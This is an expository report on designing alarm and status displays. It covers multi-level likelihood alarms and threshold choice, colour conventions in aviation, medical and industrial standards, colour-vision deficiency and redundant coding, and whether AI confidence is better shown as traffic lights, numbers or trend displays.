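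The cry-wolf effect persisted with three levels. People ignored even more alerts in total, but mostly yellow ones, which it is usually right to ignore. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that trust was higher because a yellow light only indicates a possible fault, so a good container doesn't prove it wrong, whereas a red light with no fault behind it looks like a mistake.

In the follow-up by Wiczorek and colleagues, 44 students used a binary, a three-level or a four-level alarm. They first practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after every wrong decision. The experimenters then told them the true PPVs. With the binary alarm, they answered 38 of the 68 alerts. With three levels, they answered all 16 reds and 12 of the 52 yellows. With four levels, they answered all 16 reds, 12 of the 18 ambers and 1 of the 34 yellows.

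Wrong decisions fell with each added level. Nearly all of the reliable improvement was in unnecessary repairs, and Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults. Because the students couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour, their response counts give a rough estimate of both errors. They made about 22 unnecessary repairs with the binary alarm, 11 with three levels and 9 with four, and missed about 14, 13 and 10 faults respectively. Missed faults may also have fallen by an amount that three groups of about 15 students were too small to confirm, but any such drop was much smaller than the drop in unnecessary repairs.

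The students had good reason to ignore the binary alarm. Both errors carried the same penalty, so $k$ was 1 and answering an alert was worthwhile only if the PPV was above 50%. A student who ignored all 68 alerts would have made 30 wrong decisions, compared with 40 for one who answered them all and about 36 for the students' actual responses. An operator in a control room where a missed fault can kill people has much more reason to answer an alarm with a 43% PPV.

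Other studies have also found that extra levels make people more selective. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people may answer fewer alerts with a staged alarm but are more likely to answer the true ones, especially when they are busy. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. Participants made better decisions with four or five levels than with three, but did no better with five than with four.

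The strongest result for staged alarms comes from a setting with more realistic base rates. *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) had 40 students fly a simple simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored the engines. The alarms were right either 10% or 90% of the time. The students could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it, which opened a display of the engine's condition. The study scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 means acknowledging true and false alarms equally often. When 10% of alarms were right, accuracy was 0.51 with the binary alarm and 0.77 with the staged one. When 90% were right, the students acknowledged nearly every alarm and scored 0.50 with both systems.

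### Why a stricter red light did better

The students with four levels treated red and amber much alike, and yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were mentally reducing the four-level alarm to a binary one, divided at the middle threshold. If so, a designer could get the same benefit by moving the threshold of a binary alarm instead of adding colours.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students in the same simulated plant. Three groups had the same alarms as before: loose binary, three-level and four-level. The fourth had a binary alarm with its threshold at the middle position, which gave red a PPV of 69%. This stricter alarm misses about 7 of the 30 faults by itself, while the loose one misses 1.

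The group with the strict alarm missed significantly fewer faults than each of the other groups. It was also best at telling good containers from faulty ones and made the fewest unnecessary repairs, although the differences in repairs fell just short of significance. The four-level group did better overall than the group with the loose binary alarm. The three-level group did not do significantly better than the loose binary group, which weakens the earlier findings in favour of three-level alarms.

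The strict alarm itself missed more faults but led to fewer missed faults overall, because the students using it added no errors of their own. They all answered every red light and ignored every green one. The table combines this behaviour with the response counts from the earlier study to give a rough breakdown of the misses.

| Alarm | Alerts answered | Missed by the alarm | Missed by the person | Total missed, of 30 |
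|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose binary | 38 of 68 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Three levels | 28 of 68 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Four levels | 29 of 68 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Strict binary | 34 of 34 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The strict alarm catches 23 faults and the loose one flags 29, so the loose alarm would catch more only if people answered more than about 79% of its alerts (23/29). In the Berlin experiments they answered between 55% and 70%. Designers can easily repeat this calculation for any pair of thresholds if they can roughly estimate how often operators will respond.

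Earlier studies had hinted at this. Wiczorek and Manzey mention a 2009 study in which a staged alarm with a loose first threshold did no better than a stricter binary alarm. Zirk and colleagues cite two studies in which people who could choose a binary alarm's threshold preferred a stricter one.

The result still needs some discounting because the Berlin scoring favoured the strict alarm. With equal penalties for both errors, a d′ of 1.7 and a 30% base rate, the best threshold is 1.35, where a person who follows the alarm makes about 17 wrong decisions in 100. Following the strict alarm, set at about 1.0, leads to 18 wrong decisions, and following the loose one leads to 40. If the penalty for a missed fault had been ten times that for an unnecessary repair, the best threshold would have been close to 0, not far from the loose one, and the students would have had good reason to answer every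 alert. All three of these Berlin experiments used equal penalties, so they can't show whether the strict alarm would still have done better under unequal ones.

Designers usually prefer loose thresholds, as *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper reports that modern airport systems for finding explosives in cabin baggage detect 75% to 90% of threats and give false alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags. Since hardly any passengers carry bombs, practically every alarm in daily use is false.

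Part of the reason is that people blame the alarm when it stays silent during a fault, but tend to blame the operator when the operator ignores a real alert. Zirk and colleagues doubt that developers who could be liable for missed faults will build an alarm that misses more of them, and suggest four levels as a compromise. They see medicine as a possible exception because many patients get worse gradually, so a stricter threshold often delays the alarm without missing the problem altogether.

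The four-level group missed more faults than the group with the strict alarm. The compromise may also just hide the problem. If operators learn to ignore yellow, the designer can say that the display showed the fault, even though nobody acted on it.

### When extra levels make no difference, or do harm

Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a third level in either of their cockpit experiments. In the first, student pilots kept their simulated aircraft on course slightly less well with three levels than with two (a tracking error of 282 against 265). In the second, the third level also made them worse at recognising conflicts when the flying was difficult. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the system was a likelihood alarm, because its levels reflected the distance between aircraft.

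A simpler explanation seems to be that splitting the alerts gave the pilots an extra category to think about but made red hardly more trustworthy than the binary alert. In Berlin, splitting the alerts raised the PPV of red from 43% to 88%. In the first cockpit experiment, the binary alert already had a PPV of 78%, and red in the three-level version had one of 81%. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%.

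The pilots did better with a looser threshold, the opposite of the Berlin result. This is also evidence against making every alarm stricter. But the looser cockpit alert and the strict Berlin alarm had almost the same PPV, 72% and 69%. The studies differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but in both, the binary alarm that worked better was right about seven times in ten.

A recent experiment found that extra levels can do harm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, with advice from an automatic aid. The aid's binary version labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe", and its four-level version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. Every student used both versions, and the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on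 the student's group.

At 70% and 80%, the students' performance did not differ significantly between the two versions. At 90%, they did much worse with four levels. Their average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better by accepting its advice without looking at the bags. With the binary version, they did about 11% better than the aid. Zhou suggests that the finer levels add little when the aid is nearly always right, and that the ambiguous messages cause confusion and stress.

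Confusion over the ambiguous messages can't fully explain the students' d′ of 1.87. The 90% aid should give an ambiguous message on only 16 images in 100. If the students had followed every confident message and guessed on those 16, their d′ would still have been about 2.4. They must also have overruled some of the confident messages, perhaps because the ambiguous ones made them trust the aid less in general. But each group had only six students, so one or two people could have greatly affected the average.

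In other work with very accurate aids, the extra detail neither helped nor hurt. In experiments in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, people using an aid that was right 93% of the time did about equally well whether it gave binary or graded judgements. In both cases, they fell well short of the best possible use of the advice. Bartlett and McCarley report a similar result in a related paper, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*.

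Across the experiments, extra levels helped most when the binary alarm was wrong more often than it was right:

| Experiment | PPV of the binary alarm | Effect of adding levels |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Bustamante | 10% | Much better choice of which alarms to answer |
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 43% | Fewer wrong decisions, more orders completed |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | 43% | Fewer unnecessary repairs, no significant change in misses |
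| Zirk and colleagues | 43% | Better with four levels, no significant gain with three |
| Zhou, 70% and 80% aids | 50% and 63% | No significant difference |
| Wickens and Colcombe | 72% and 78% | No benefit, some costs |
| Zhou, 90% aid | 79% | Worse |
| Clark and Bustamante | 90% | None |

The table can't give an exact cut-off because the tasks and measures differ, but it suggests that a designer whose binary alarm is usually right should keep it as it is.

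### Setting the thresholds

There is a formula for the best threshold if the operator follows the alarm exactly. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, gives it for the case where both errors cost the same. With $b$ for the base rate, $k$ for the relative cost of a miss, and the scale starting at the centre of the normal curve, the general form is:

$$t^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b\,k}\right)$$

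The best threshold is higher when faults are rarer and lower when misses are more harmful. For the Berlin monitor with a 1% base rate, if a miss is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary response, the two effects cancel out almost exactly and the best threshold is 0.84. The alarm then catches 80% of faults, but its PPV is only 4%. People in the experiments ignored many alerts that were right ten times as often, so operators may well ignore too many of these for 0.84 to be the best threshold in practice. The formula gives a sensible starting point, but the designer then has to allow for how people will respond.

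Another approach is to decide first how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, and then catch as many faults as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a driving aid that uses sound to detect hazards the cameras can't see. The limit has to be in units that are meaningful to a driver, such as false alarms per hour, because the aid checks short windows of sound so often that a 1% false-alarm rate led to 58 false alarms an hour. That figure is uncertain, since it is based on roughly six alarms in about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

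Moving the threshold won't fix a monitor that barely separates faults from normal cases. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) reports tests of alerts for AI agents whose performance is degrading. At the loosest threshold, 58% of alerts were real and the system caught 47.5% of the degraded cases. At a much stricter threshold, 74% of alerts were real, but the system caught only 8.5% of the degraded cases. Because 53% of all the cases in the test were degraded, random alerts would have been right almost as often as those at the loosest threshold, where d′ was only about 0.2. A designer with a monitor like this should look for a better signal before choosing colours for the display.

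For a new display, the evidence supports roughly this procedure:

1. Decide what the operator should do at each level. Amber is worth adding only if it calls for something different from red, such as a quick check instead of a stop.
2. Use past cases to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate at several thresholds. Then work out the PPV and the number of alerts per shift with the base rate expected in real use, which is usually far lower than in the test data.
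3. Put the red threshold where operators are likely to answer nearly every alert. In the laboratory, a PPV of about 70% was enough. Zirk and colleagues cite an experiment in which the share of people who answered almost every alarm rose from 8% at a PPV of 50% to 90% at a PPV of 90%.
4. If red at that threshold catches enough of the faults, stop there. If it misses too many, add amber below it, but only as far down as the operator's cheaper response is still worth its cost.
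5. Compare designs by the number of faults that nobody acted on, counting both the alarm's misses and the operator's.

Often no threshold satisfies both the third and fourth steps. With a d′ of 1.7 and a 1% base rate, an alarm with a PPV of 70% would catch only about 2% of faults. The designer then needs a better sensor or a response that doesn't depend on the operator's trust. Some airports can send every bag that sets off the explosives detector straight to a second inspection, so the X-ray screener doesn't have to decide whether to believe the alarm. Huegli and colleagues recommend considering this, although high false-alarm rates can slow the checkpoint.

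The evidence for this procedure is limited. Nearly all the participants in the experiments on levels were students, and most used an alarm for no more than a few hours. The Berlin participants practised with feedback on every mistake, and in the two later experiments they also learned the exact PPVs, which real operators almost never know. Faults made up 30% of cases in the Berlin experiments and the X-ray study, and more than half in the cockpit experiments. The 70% figure comes from people who had no information besides the light. Operators who can quickly check an alert against other data may be willing to respond to much less reliable alerts.

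## Choosing colours and backing them up with other cues

Operators have to tell the levels of a display apart at a glance, and most displays use colour for this. Red for danger, amber for caution and green for normal are familiar enough that designers rarely have to explain them. Regulators in several industries have written these meanings into rules, largely to protect what people have already learned. The experimental evidence on colour is much scarcer, and it gives some support to the conventional colours but little reason to rely on colour alone. About one man in twelve also has trouble telling these colours apart.

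### What the rules require

Aviation has one of the most precise rules, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, which has applied to large aircraft in the US since January 2011. It ranks cockpit alerts, from most to least serious, as warnings, cautions and advisories. A warning needs the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response, a caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory needs awareness and may need a later response. Warnings must be red, cautions must be amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green. Manufacturers must also limit other uses of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit.

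The US helicopter rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* (1976), has the same red and amber but also makes green the colour for safe operation. The large-aircraft rule covers only abnormal conditions, so it has no category for a light that means all is well. In other industries, the main standards are similar:

| Field | Red | Amber or yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
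| Large aircraft | Act immediately | Be aware now, act later | Not allowed for alerts |
| Helicopters | Hazard that may need immediate action | Action may be needed later | Safe operation |
| Machinery (IEC 60073) | Danger or fault | Abnormal condition | Normal condition |
| Medical devices (1992 standard) | Emergency, fast flashing | Abnormal, slow flashing; change of status, steady | Not an alarm colour |
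| Nuclear control rooms (NUREG-0700) | Danger | Caution | Safe or normal |

The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) machinery standard, *Basic and safety principles for man-machine interface, marking and identification* (2002), lets the user choose whether a colour describes the state of the equipment, the condition of the process, or the effect on people, property and the environment. These can conflict. For example, an emergency cooling pump that starts up is working normally, but it is running because the process is in trouble, so the designer has to decide whether its light describes the pump or the process. A draft revision with the same title (2026) is out for comment.

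Nuclear plants have had a similar conflict. NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms, associates red with danger and green with safety. But American power stations have long used red for an open valve or a running pump, and green for a closed valve or a stopped pump. On a panel with both conventions, a red light can mean that a pump is running or that something is wrong.

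### What Airbus and Boeing disputed

When the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, revised their cockpit rules together, manufacturers' objections showed where a simple colour code becomes difficult. Airbus used amber for abnormal conditions but yellow for ordinary information, such as the symbol for the aircraft or a flight path the crew had not yet confirmed. It argued that crews easily told the two apart, and warned that new colours in future models would confuse pilots who also flew the more than 5,000 Airbus aircraft already in service.

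EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2009-12* (2011) rejected the distinction between amber and yellow because the two colours look too similar. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the final US rule with replies to comments, cited research that found high confusion between them. Both regulators still allow yellow for ordinary information if the manufacturer limits its use and it does not interfere with alerts.

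Airbus also wanted to keep flashing green for readings that were approaching a limit, such as falling engine oil. EASA refused because green "should never represent something non-normal". A third dispute was about the red flags that appear when a navigation instrument fails. Losing a radio beacon may require immediate action during an approach, but not in cruise. Airbus wanted a red flag in both cases because the instrument can't detect the phase of flight. The FAA replied that pilots would respond more slowly to a red flag that only sometimes needs an immediate response.

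Boeing used amber for both cautions and advisories, which the FAA proposed to ban. Boeing and Airbus replied that they knew of no accident or incident caused by crews confusing the two levels, and that cockpits have few colours to spare. FAA guidance recommends no more than six in total. The FAA dropped the ban but recommended a separate colour for advisories where possible. David McKenney, who commented on the European proposal, objected that sharing amber defeats the purpose of a colour code, especially when many messages of both kinds are on the screen.

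The regulators relied mostly on precedent, safety records and the similarity of amber and yellow. The lack of known accidents is fairly weak evidence, because a crew's two-second hesitation over an amber message will rarely appear in an accident report. It does suggest that a shared colour is tolerable if other cues separate the levels, as the FAA requires.

### Why overuse weakens a colour

Red is useful partly because operators already know it from traffic lights, emergency-stop buttons and warning signs. In the Norwegian workplace rules listed by Arbeidstilsynet, the country's labour inspectorate, red signs can mean stop, shut down or evacuate, yellow or amber signs mean take care, and green signs mean no danger or return to normal. If a display used purple for danger, every operator would have to learn its meaning and might forget it under stress.

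The rest of its value comes from salience, which is how much an item catches the eye because it differs from its surroundings. A single red symbol on a grey screen is easy to find. If the screen also shows 40 running pumps in red, the operator has to search for a new alert among 41 red items. The FAA gives both reasons for restricting the alert colours. Crews who often see red and amber elsewhere may stop treating them as urgent, and may need extra time to work out whether a coloured item is an alert. Manufacturers who want to use these colours for something else must show an operational need, such as marking dangerous weather on a radar display. Marketing reasons typically don't qualify.

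Many newer control-room displays apply the same principle to the whole screen. They show pipes, tanks and running pumps in darker greys on a light grey background, and use bright colour only for abnormal conditions. When nothing is brightly coloured, an operator can see from across the room that no alert is showing.

A frozen grey screen looks just as reassuring, so the display still needs to show when its readings were last updated.

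### Operators who can't tell the colours apart

Human colour vision depends on three types of cone, the cells in the eye that respond to different ranges of wavelengths. In red-green colour-vision deficiency, one of two particular types is missing or responds to the wrong range. Red, amber and green can then look like similar shades of yellow or brown. Some people with the deficiency also see red as much darker than other people do, so a red lamp in a bright room can seem to be off.

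Red-green colour blindness is usually inherited through the X chromosome, so it is far more common in men. About 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have it, and the share is lower in many other populations. At 8%, a control room with ten men has a 57% chance of including at least one who has it. Airlines can require pilots to pass a colour-vision test, but a company that gives all its staff a dashboard for supervising AI agents usually can't.

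People with normal colour vision can also miss colour cues, for example when sunlight washes out a screen or a dashboard is printed in black and white. In its comments to EASA, the Swedish Transport Agency noted that pilots may one day wear glasses that block certain wavelengths to protect them from laser pointers, and that the glasses would also filter those colours on their displays. The FAA's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013) recommends checking, under the expected lighting, that red looks red, that amber looks amber and that crews can tell the colours apart. This check may need the final hardware, because the result depends on the type of screen.

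### Other ways to show the level

The usual remedy is redundant coding, which means giving the same information in more than one way. The IEC warns that a single means of coding is often not enough. The alternatives it lists include shape, position and flashing for visual signals; type of sound, pitch and rhythm for acoustic signals; and shape and vibration for tactile signals.

Most pilots' head-up displays, which project information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, have only one colour, so designers need other cues to distinguish alert levels. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) suggests shape, location, texture, outline boxes, brightness and size, with flashing where appropriate. Boeing argued that an alert on a head-up display need not show its level if the instrument panel below already did. The FAA disagreed, because a pilot looking through the head-up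 display may miss what is on the panel.

For warnings and cautions, US and European rules also require cues for at least two senses. Cessna thought this excessive for some cautions, but the FAA kept the requirement because both levels require immediate crew awareness. Embraer objected that one sense works well for some alerts, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls when the aircraft is about to stall. EASA replied that crews can hear the shaker as well as feel it. EASA also removed an exception for failure flags on the main flight display from its draft guidance, because a busy crew could overlook a purely visual flag during landing.

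Medical alarms add flashing to colour. In the standard from ISO (1992), the red high-priority light flashes 1.4 to 2.8 times a second and the yellow medium-priority light 0.4 to 0.8 times, so a nurse who can't tell red from yellow can still distinguish them by speed. The low-priority light is a steady yellow. The current standard for medical alarm systems is the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). *Visual alarm signals*, an annotated extract from it, describes optional exclamation marks, one for low priority, two for medium and three for high. It discourages flashing text, which is hard to read. According to *Subclause 6.3.2*, which explains the reasoning behind the standard, the committee considered alarm symbols that differed only in their number of curved lines, but feared that people couldn't tell them apart from 1 to 4 metres away.

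### Redesigning a three-colour light

Suppose the hospital with the AI mammogram tool has one lamp for the tool's condition. The lamp is green when the tool is normal, amber when this month's images have changed and red when the tool makes too many errors. A quick way to test it is to convert a screenshot to greyscale. The brightness of a colour on a standard screen is its relative luminance:

$$Y = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B$$

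Here $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 1. Screens store colours as codes from 0 to 255, which a program has to convert to amounts of light first. If the designer has picked pure red (255, 0, 0), amber (255, 192, 0) and a medium green (0, 148, 0), the results are:

| Lamp | Relative luminance | Code of the matching grey |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.21 | 127 |
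| Amber | 0.59 | 202 |
| Red | 0.21 | 127 |

In greyscale, the lamp's red and green become the same grey, so it looks identical when the tool is normal and when nobody should be using it. Few colour-blind people see only in grey, so this test is stricter than most of them need, but a display that passes it does not depend on hue.

Changing the green to a lighter shade would separate the greys, but an operator who sees one lamp at a time has nothing to compare it with. The safer remedy is to replace the lamp with three fixed positions in a row, light up only the current one, and give each its own shape and words:

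| State | Colour | Position and shape | Words | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Left, circle | NORMAL | None |
| Inputs changed | Amber | Centre, triangle with one exclamation mark | CHECK A SAMPLE | One short tone |
| Degraded | Red | Right, square with three exclamation marks | DO NOT USE TOOL | Repeated tone until someone acknowledges it |
| Monitor not working | None | Dashed outline around all three positions | NO DATA SINCE 10:40 | Two short tones |

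Grey is a natural choice for the "unknown" state, but in a greyscale image it could look like any of the other states' colours, so the dashed outline and the words have to identify it.

The lettering should be black. A common measure of legibility is the contrast ratio, calculated by adding 0.05 to the luminances of the letters and the background, then dividing the larger sum by the smaller. Black letters have a ratio of about 5.2 on this green, 12.8 on the amber and 5.3 on the red. White letters have about 4.0 on the green and red, and only 1.6 on the amber. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text, so white falls short on all three colours.

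The designer can remove one cue at a time and ask radiologists to name the state. Position no longer shows the state if a phone version displays only the current symbol, sound is lost in a muted reading room, and the words may be too small to read from the doorway. Radiologists should still be able to name the state when any one of these cues is missing.

### Does red make people respond faster?

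Convention is a good reason to use red for danger, but it doesn't show that red makes people act sooner. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the hue. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (el Jouhri, el Sharkawy et al., 2023) reports such an experiment, run in a driving simulator in Delft. The 45 drivers, aged 18 to 28, played a phone game while the simulated car drove itself. Four times in about half an hour, the car prompted them to take over and brake.

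One group of 15 heard only a repeating sound. The other two groups heard the same sound, saw a brake pedal and the word "Brake" on a screen, and had coloured lighting around the cabin. The lighting and screen were red for one group and blue for the other.

Drivers with the screen and lighting reacted faster than those with sound alone, a significant difference. It shows the value of the extra cues but not of colour, since the sound-only group had neither the instruction to brake nor any light. The red and blue groups differed only in hue. Drivers rated red light as much more urgent than blue (3.9 against 2.1 on a five-point scale), but their reaction times did not differ significantly:

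| Group | Average reaction time | Took over without the car intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 3.23 s | 7.5% |
| Sound, screen and blue light | 3.08 s | 11% |
| Sound, screen and red light | 2.81 s | 26% |

The differences in successful takeovers were not significant either. In most cases the car braked by itself, because it intervened whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. Most drivers wrongly thought they had handled the situation themselves.

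The study was too small to show whether hue makes a difference. The red group was faster than the blue group in all four takeovers, by an average of 0.27 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 7.5 metres in that time. A rough 95% interval, based on the published averages and spreads, runs from blue being 0.3 seconds faster to red being 0.8 seconds faster. Red could therefore still have an advantage large enough to matter on a motorway.

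el Jouhri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Friedrich and Vollrath on displays for supervising several drones. There, red led to significantly faster reactions than yellow in situations that called for a quick response. Operators of such a display have to find the urgent item among others, so colour may help more there than in a car where the whole cabin lights up.

### Whose state does the colour describe?

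A driver who sees the word "Brake" on a red background knows what to do, but a coloured light without words can be ambiguous, even to people with normal colour vision. The problem is clearest in research on automated cars, which may need lights at the front to show pedestrians whether the car will stop. A green light could mean that the pedestrian can go, or that the car is going and the pedestrian should wait.

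Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019), in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, showed 1,319 people online a photo of an approaching car with a display on its front bumper. The display was blank or had one of four messages, and each version appeared in green, white and red, so colour varied alone within each message. Respondents said whether they would feel safe to cross. The shares who answered yes for three of the five displays were:

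| Display | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | 86% | 81% | 64% |
| "Will stop" | 70% | 66% | 57% |
| Coloured light, no words | 25% | 15% | 20% |

Words had a much larger effect than colour. Adding "Walk" to a plain green light raised the share by 61 percentage points, while changing the colour of "Walk" from red to green raised it by 22. With "Don't walk", colour made almost no difference (20% for green and 19% for red). About a quarter of respondents were unsure what the lights without words meant, and one asked, "for whom is red?"

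The survey measured what people said about still photos, not whether they would step into the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also excluded 679 people who misidentified the colour of more than three of the 15 displays. They did this to remove careless respondents but may also have removed some colour-blind ones, so colour could have a smaller effect in a general population.

In a follow-up, *External Human-Machine Interfaces*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2020) tested 729 colours without words on the same photo, with each participant rating 100 of them. For "please cross", 1,444 people rated colours close to pure green highest, with medians of about 90 out of 100. For "please do not cross", red had the highest median rating (89) among 1,326 people, but they disagreed widely. Some thought green suited that message, possibly because they took the green light to mean that the car was about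 to go.

The paper recommends green for "please cross". For "please do not cross", it advises against both red and green and suggests a more neutral colour such as cyan, yellow or purple. These colours avoid the confusion mainly because they have no strong meaning already, so pedestrians would have to learn their meaning or get the message from another cue.

This study also tested colour vision and classed 5.6% of the men and 2.6% of the women as colour-blind. The figure for women is well above the usual estimates, perhaps because a six-item test on people's own screens is unreliable. Colour-blind participants ranked the colours in much the same order as everyone else, but their ratings of red and green were less extreme.

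Even a careful design team can choose the wrong perspective. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin in which a steady green strip on a car meant it was waiting and a fast-moving red strip meant it was driving. Participants thought green meant the car was moving and red meant it was stopping.

The same confusion can arise with AI agents. A green status card could mean that the agent is running, that it has finished or that the user has nothing to do. In ParallelPilot, green means finished and ready to inspect, so a user who takes it to mean "nothing to do" will leave the work unchecked. Naming the agent or the user in each label removes the ambiguity, for example "Agent finished" on one line and "You: check the result" on the next.

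The colour should then follow the second line. The cockpit rule does this by using red to show how soon the crew has to respond, not which part has failed. An agent that has stopped for permission may be working perfectly, but its card should not be green if the user has to act before it can continue.

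## Traffic lights compared with numbers, words and trend displays

A coloured light shows which band a measured value falls into, but not the value itself. The designer could instead show the value as a number, a word such as "likely" or a line on a graph. In experiments, changing the format alone has had small and inconsistent effects. The choice of which quantity to display has usually mattered more, and so has whether that quantity could change what the operator should do.

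### What a traffic light leaves out and what it adds

An AI tool might give each recommendation a confidence between 0 and 1 and show a green light from 0.80 up, yellow from 0.40 and red below that. Recommendations at 0.41 and 0.79 both get a yellow light, although the second is almost twice as likely to be right if the tool is calibrated. Recommendations at 0.79 and 0.81 get different colors, although their confidence is nearly the same. The light also doesn't show whether confidence is rising or falling. It stays green even if the tool's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.81 in ten minutes.

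None of this does any harm if the operator has only two options and the boundary is in the right place. Suppose it takes one minute to check a recommendation and $C$ minutes to repair the damage from accepting a wrong one. If a check always finds the error, the rule for answering alerts applies here too, and checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above $1/C$. With a calibrated tool and $C = 5$, the boundary is a confidence of 0.80, and an operator who checks everything that isn't green makes the same choices as one who reads the numbers perfectly. For $C = 20$, the boundary is 0.95. If the operator handles both kinds of job, a single boundary for green can't suit both, and a number becomes more useful. But each operator then has to work out the right boundary, perhaps in a hurry.

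A number's usefulness also depends on how well it is calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's advice, well-calibrated confidence scores significantly improved their accuracy.

### Lights against numbers in Aachen

The most direct comparison of traffic lights with numbers is a study from RWTH Aachen University, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026). In it, 104 people answered customers' emails for a fictional company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, they chose one of eight ready-made replies, which an AI had ranked by how likely they were to fit. One group of 51 saw the AI's certainty as traffic lights, and the other 53 saw it as decimal numbers.

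Participants answered four emails without help. They then answered ten with the AI, having learned that its first choice was right 80% of the time. On two of the ten, the AI's first choice was wrong and its second was correct. The wrong choice carried a warning, either a yellow light or a number below 0.80.

Over all ten emails the groups did about equally well, with 91% of answers correct for the lights and 92% for the numbers. They differed significantly on three emails:

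| Email | AI's first choice | AI's second choice | Correct with lights | Correct with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Not reported | Not reported | 41 of 51 (80%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| VI | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 43 of 51 (84%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
| IX | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 45 of 51 (88%) | 35 of 53 (66%) |

In email VI, the correct reply had a red light, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. In email IX, two yellow lights made the replies look equally suitable, so participants had to decide for themselves, while the numbers made the wrong reply look better. Markus and colleagues give much the same explanations. If these are right, the lights helped in email IX by hiding a difference that favored the wrong reply. Hiding such a difference could hurt performance when the AI's first choice is right.

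The scores can't be the whole explanation, though. The gap between the two numbers was larger in email VI (0.26) than in email IX (0.14), yet only 2 of the 53 people with numbers got VI wrong, while 18 got IX wrong. If people had simply followed the bigger number, VI should have misled them at least as often. Email IX may have been harder, but we can't tell from this experiment because the researchers did not randomise the order of the emails or which ones came with an uncertain recommendation.

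The paper is also inconsistent about which emails the AI got wrong. Its discussion first lists IV and IX, but then explains the results for VI and IX and calls the effect on IV a puzzle. VI and IX are probably the right pair, because the explanation for VI makes sense only if the AI's first choice there was wrong. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because the paper tests nine emails separately. None of the three p-values (0.007, 0.012 and 0.039) is below 0.0056, the threshold under a strict correction for nine tests.

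Lights did not make the work feel easier either. Participants rated their task load at 32 out of 100 with lights and 27 with numbers, but the difference was not significant. Markus and colleagues suggest that numbers always show which option ranks first, while two lights of the same colour leave the user to choose between them.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

Pilots in an older experiment benefited from seeing how an aid's confidence changed. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half had a trend display, a graph of the aid's confidence in its current advice and its last few recommendations.

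Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But these pilots had more information than the others. The experiment therefore shows the value of up-to-date information about the aid's confidence, but not whether the trend line itself helped. A number or a light that changed with each recommendation might have worked as well.

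It is also unclear whether the graph took attention away from other instruments. Pilots in both groups missed every equipment failure they were supposed to notice, so the failures could not reveal any difference between the groups (Price, 2012, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, dissertation, Clemson University).

The aid's low-confidence advice was unusually bad. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy on average even though it meant rejecting the quarter that was right.

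Stating confidence in words was less successful in the 2024 paper. In its experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also got a note that the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%. The notes had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

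The students did use the notes. When the system was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of both the right and the wrong advice and took longer to decide, but they didn't get better at telling good advice from bad.

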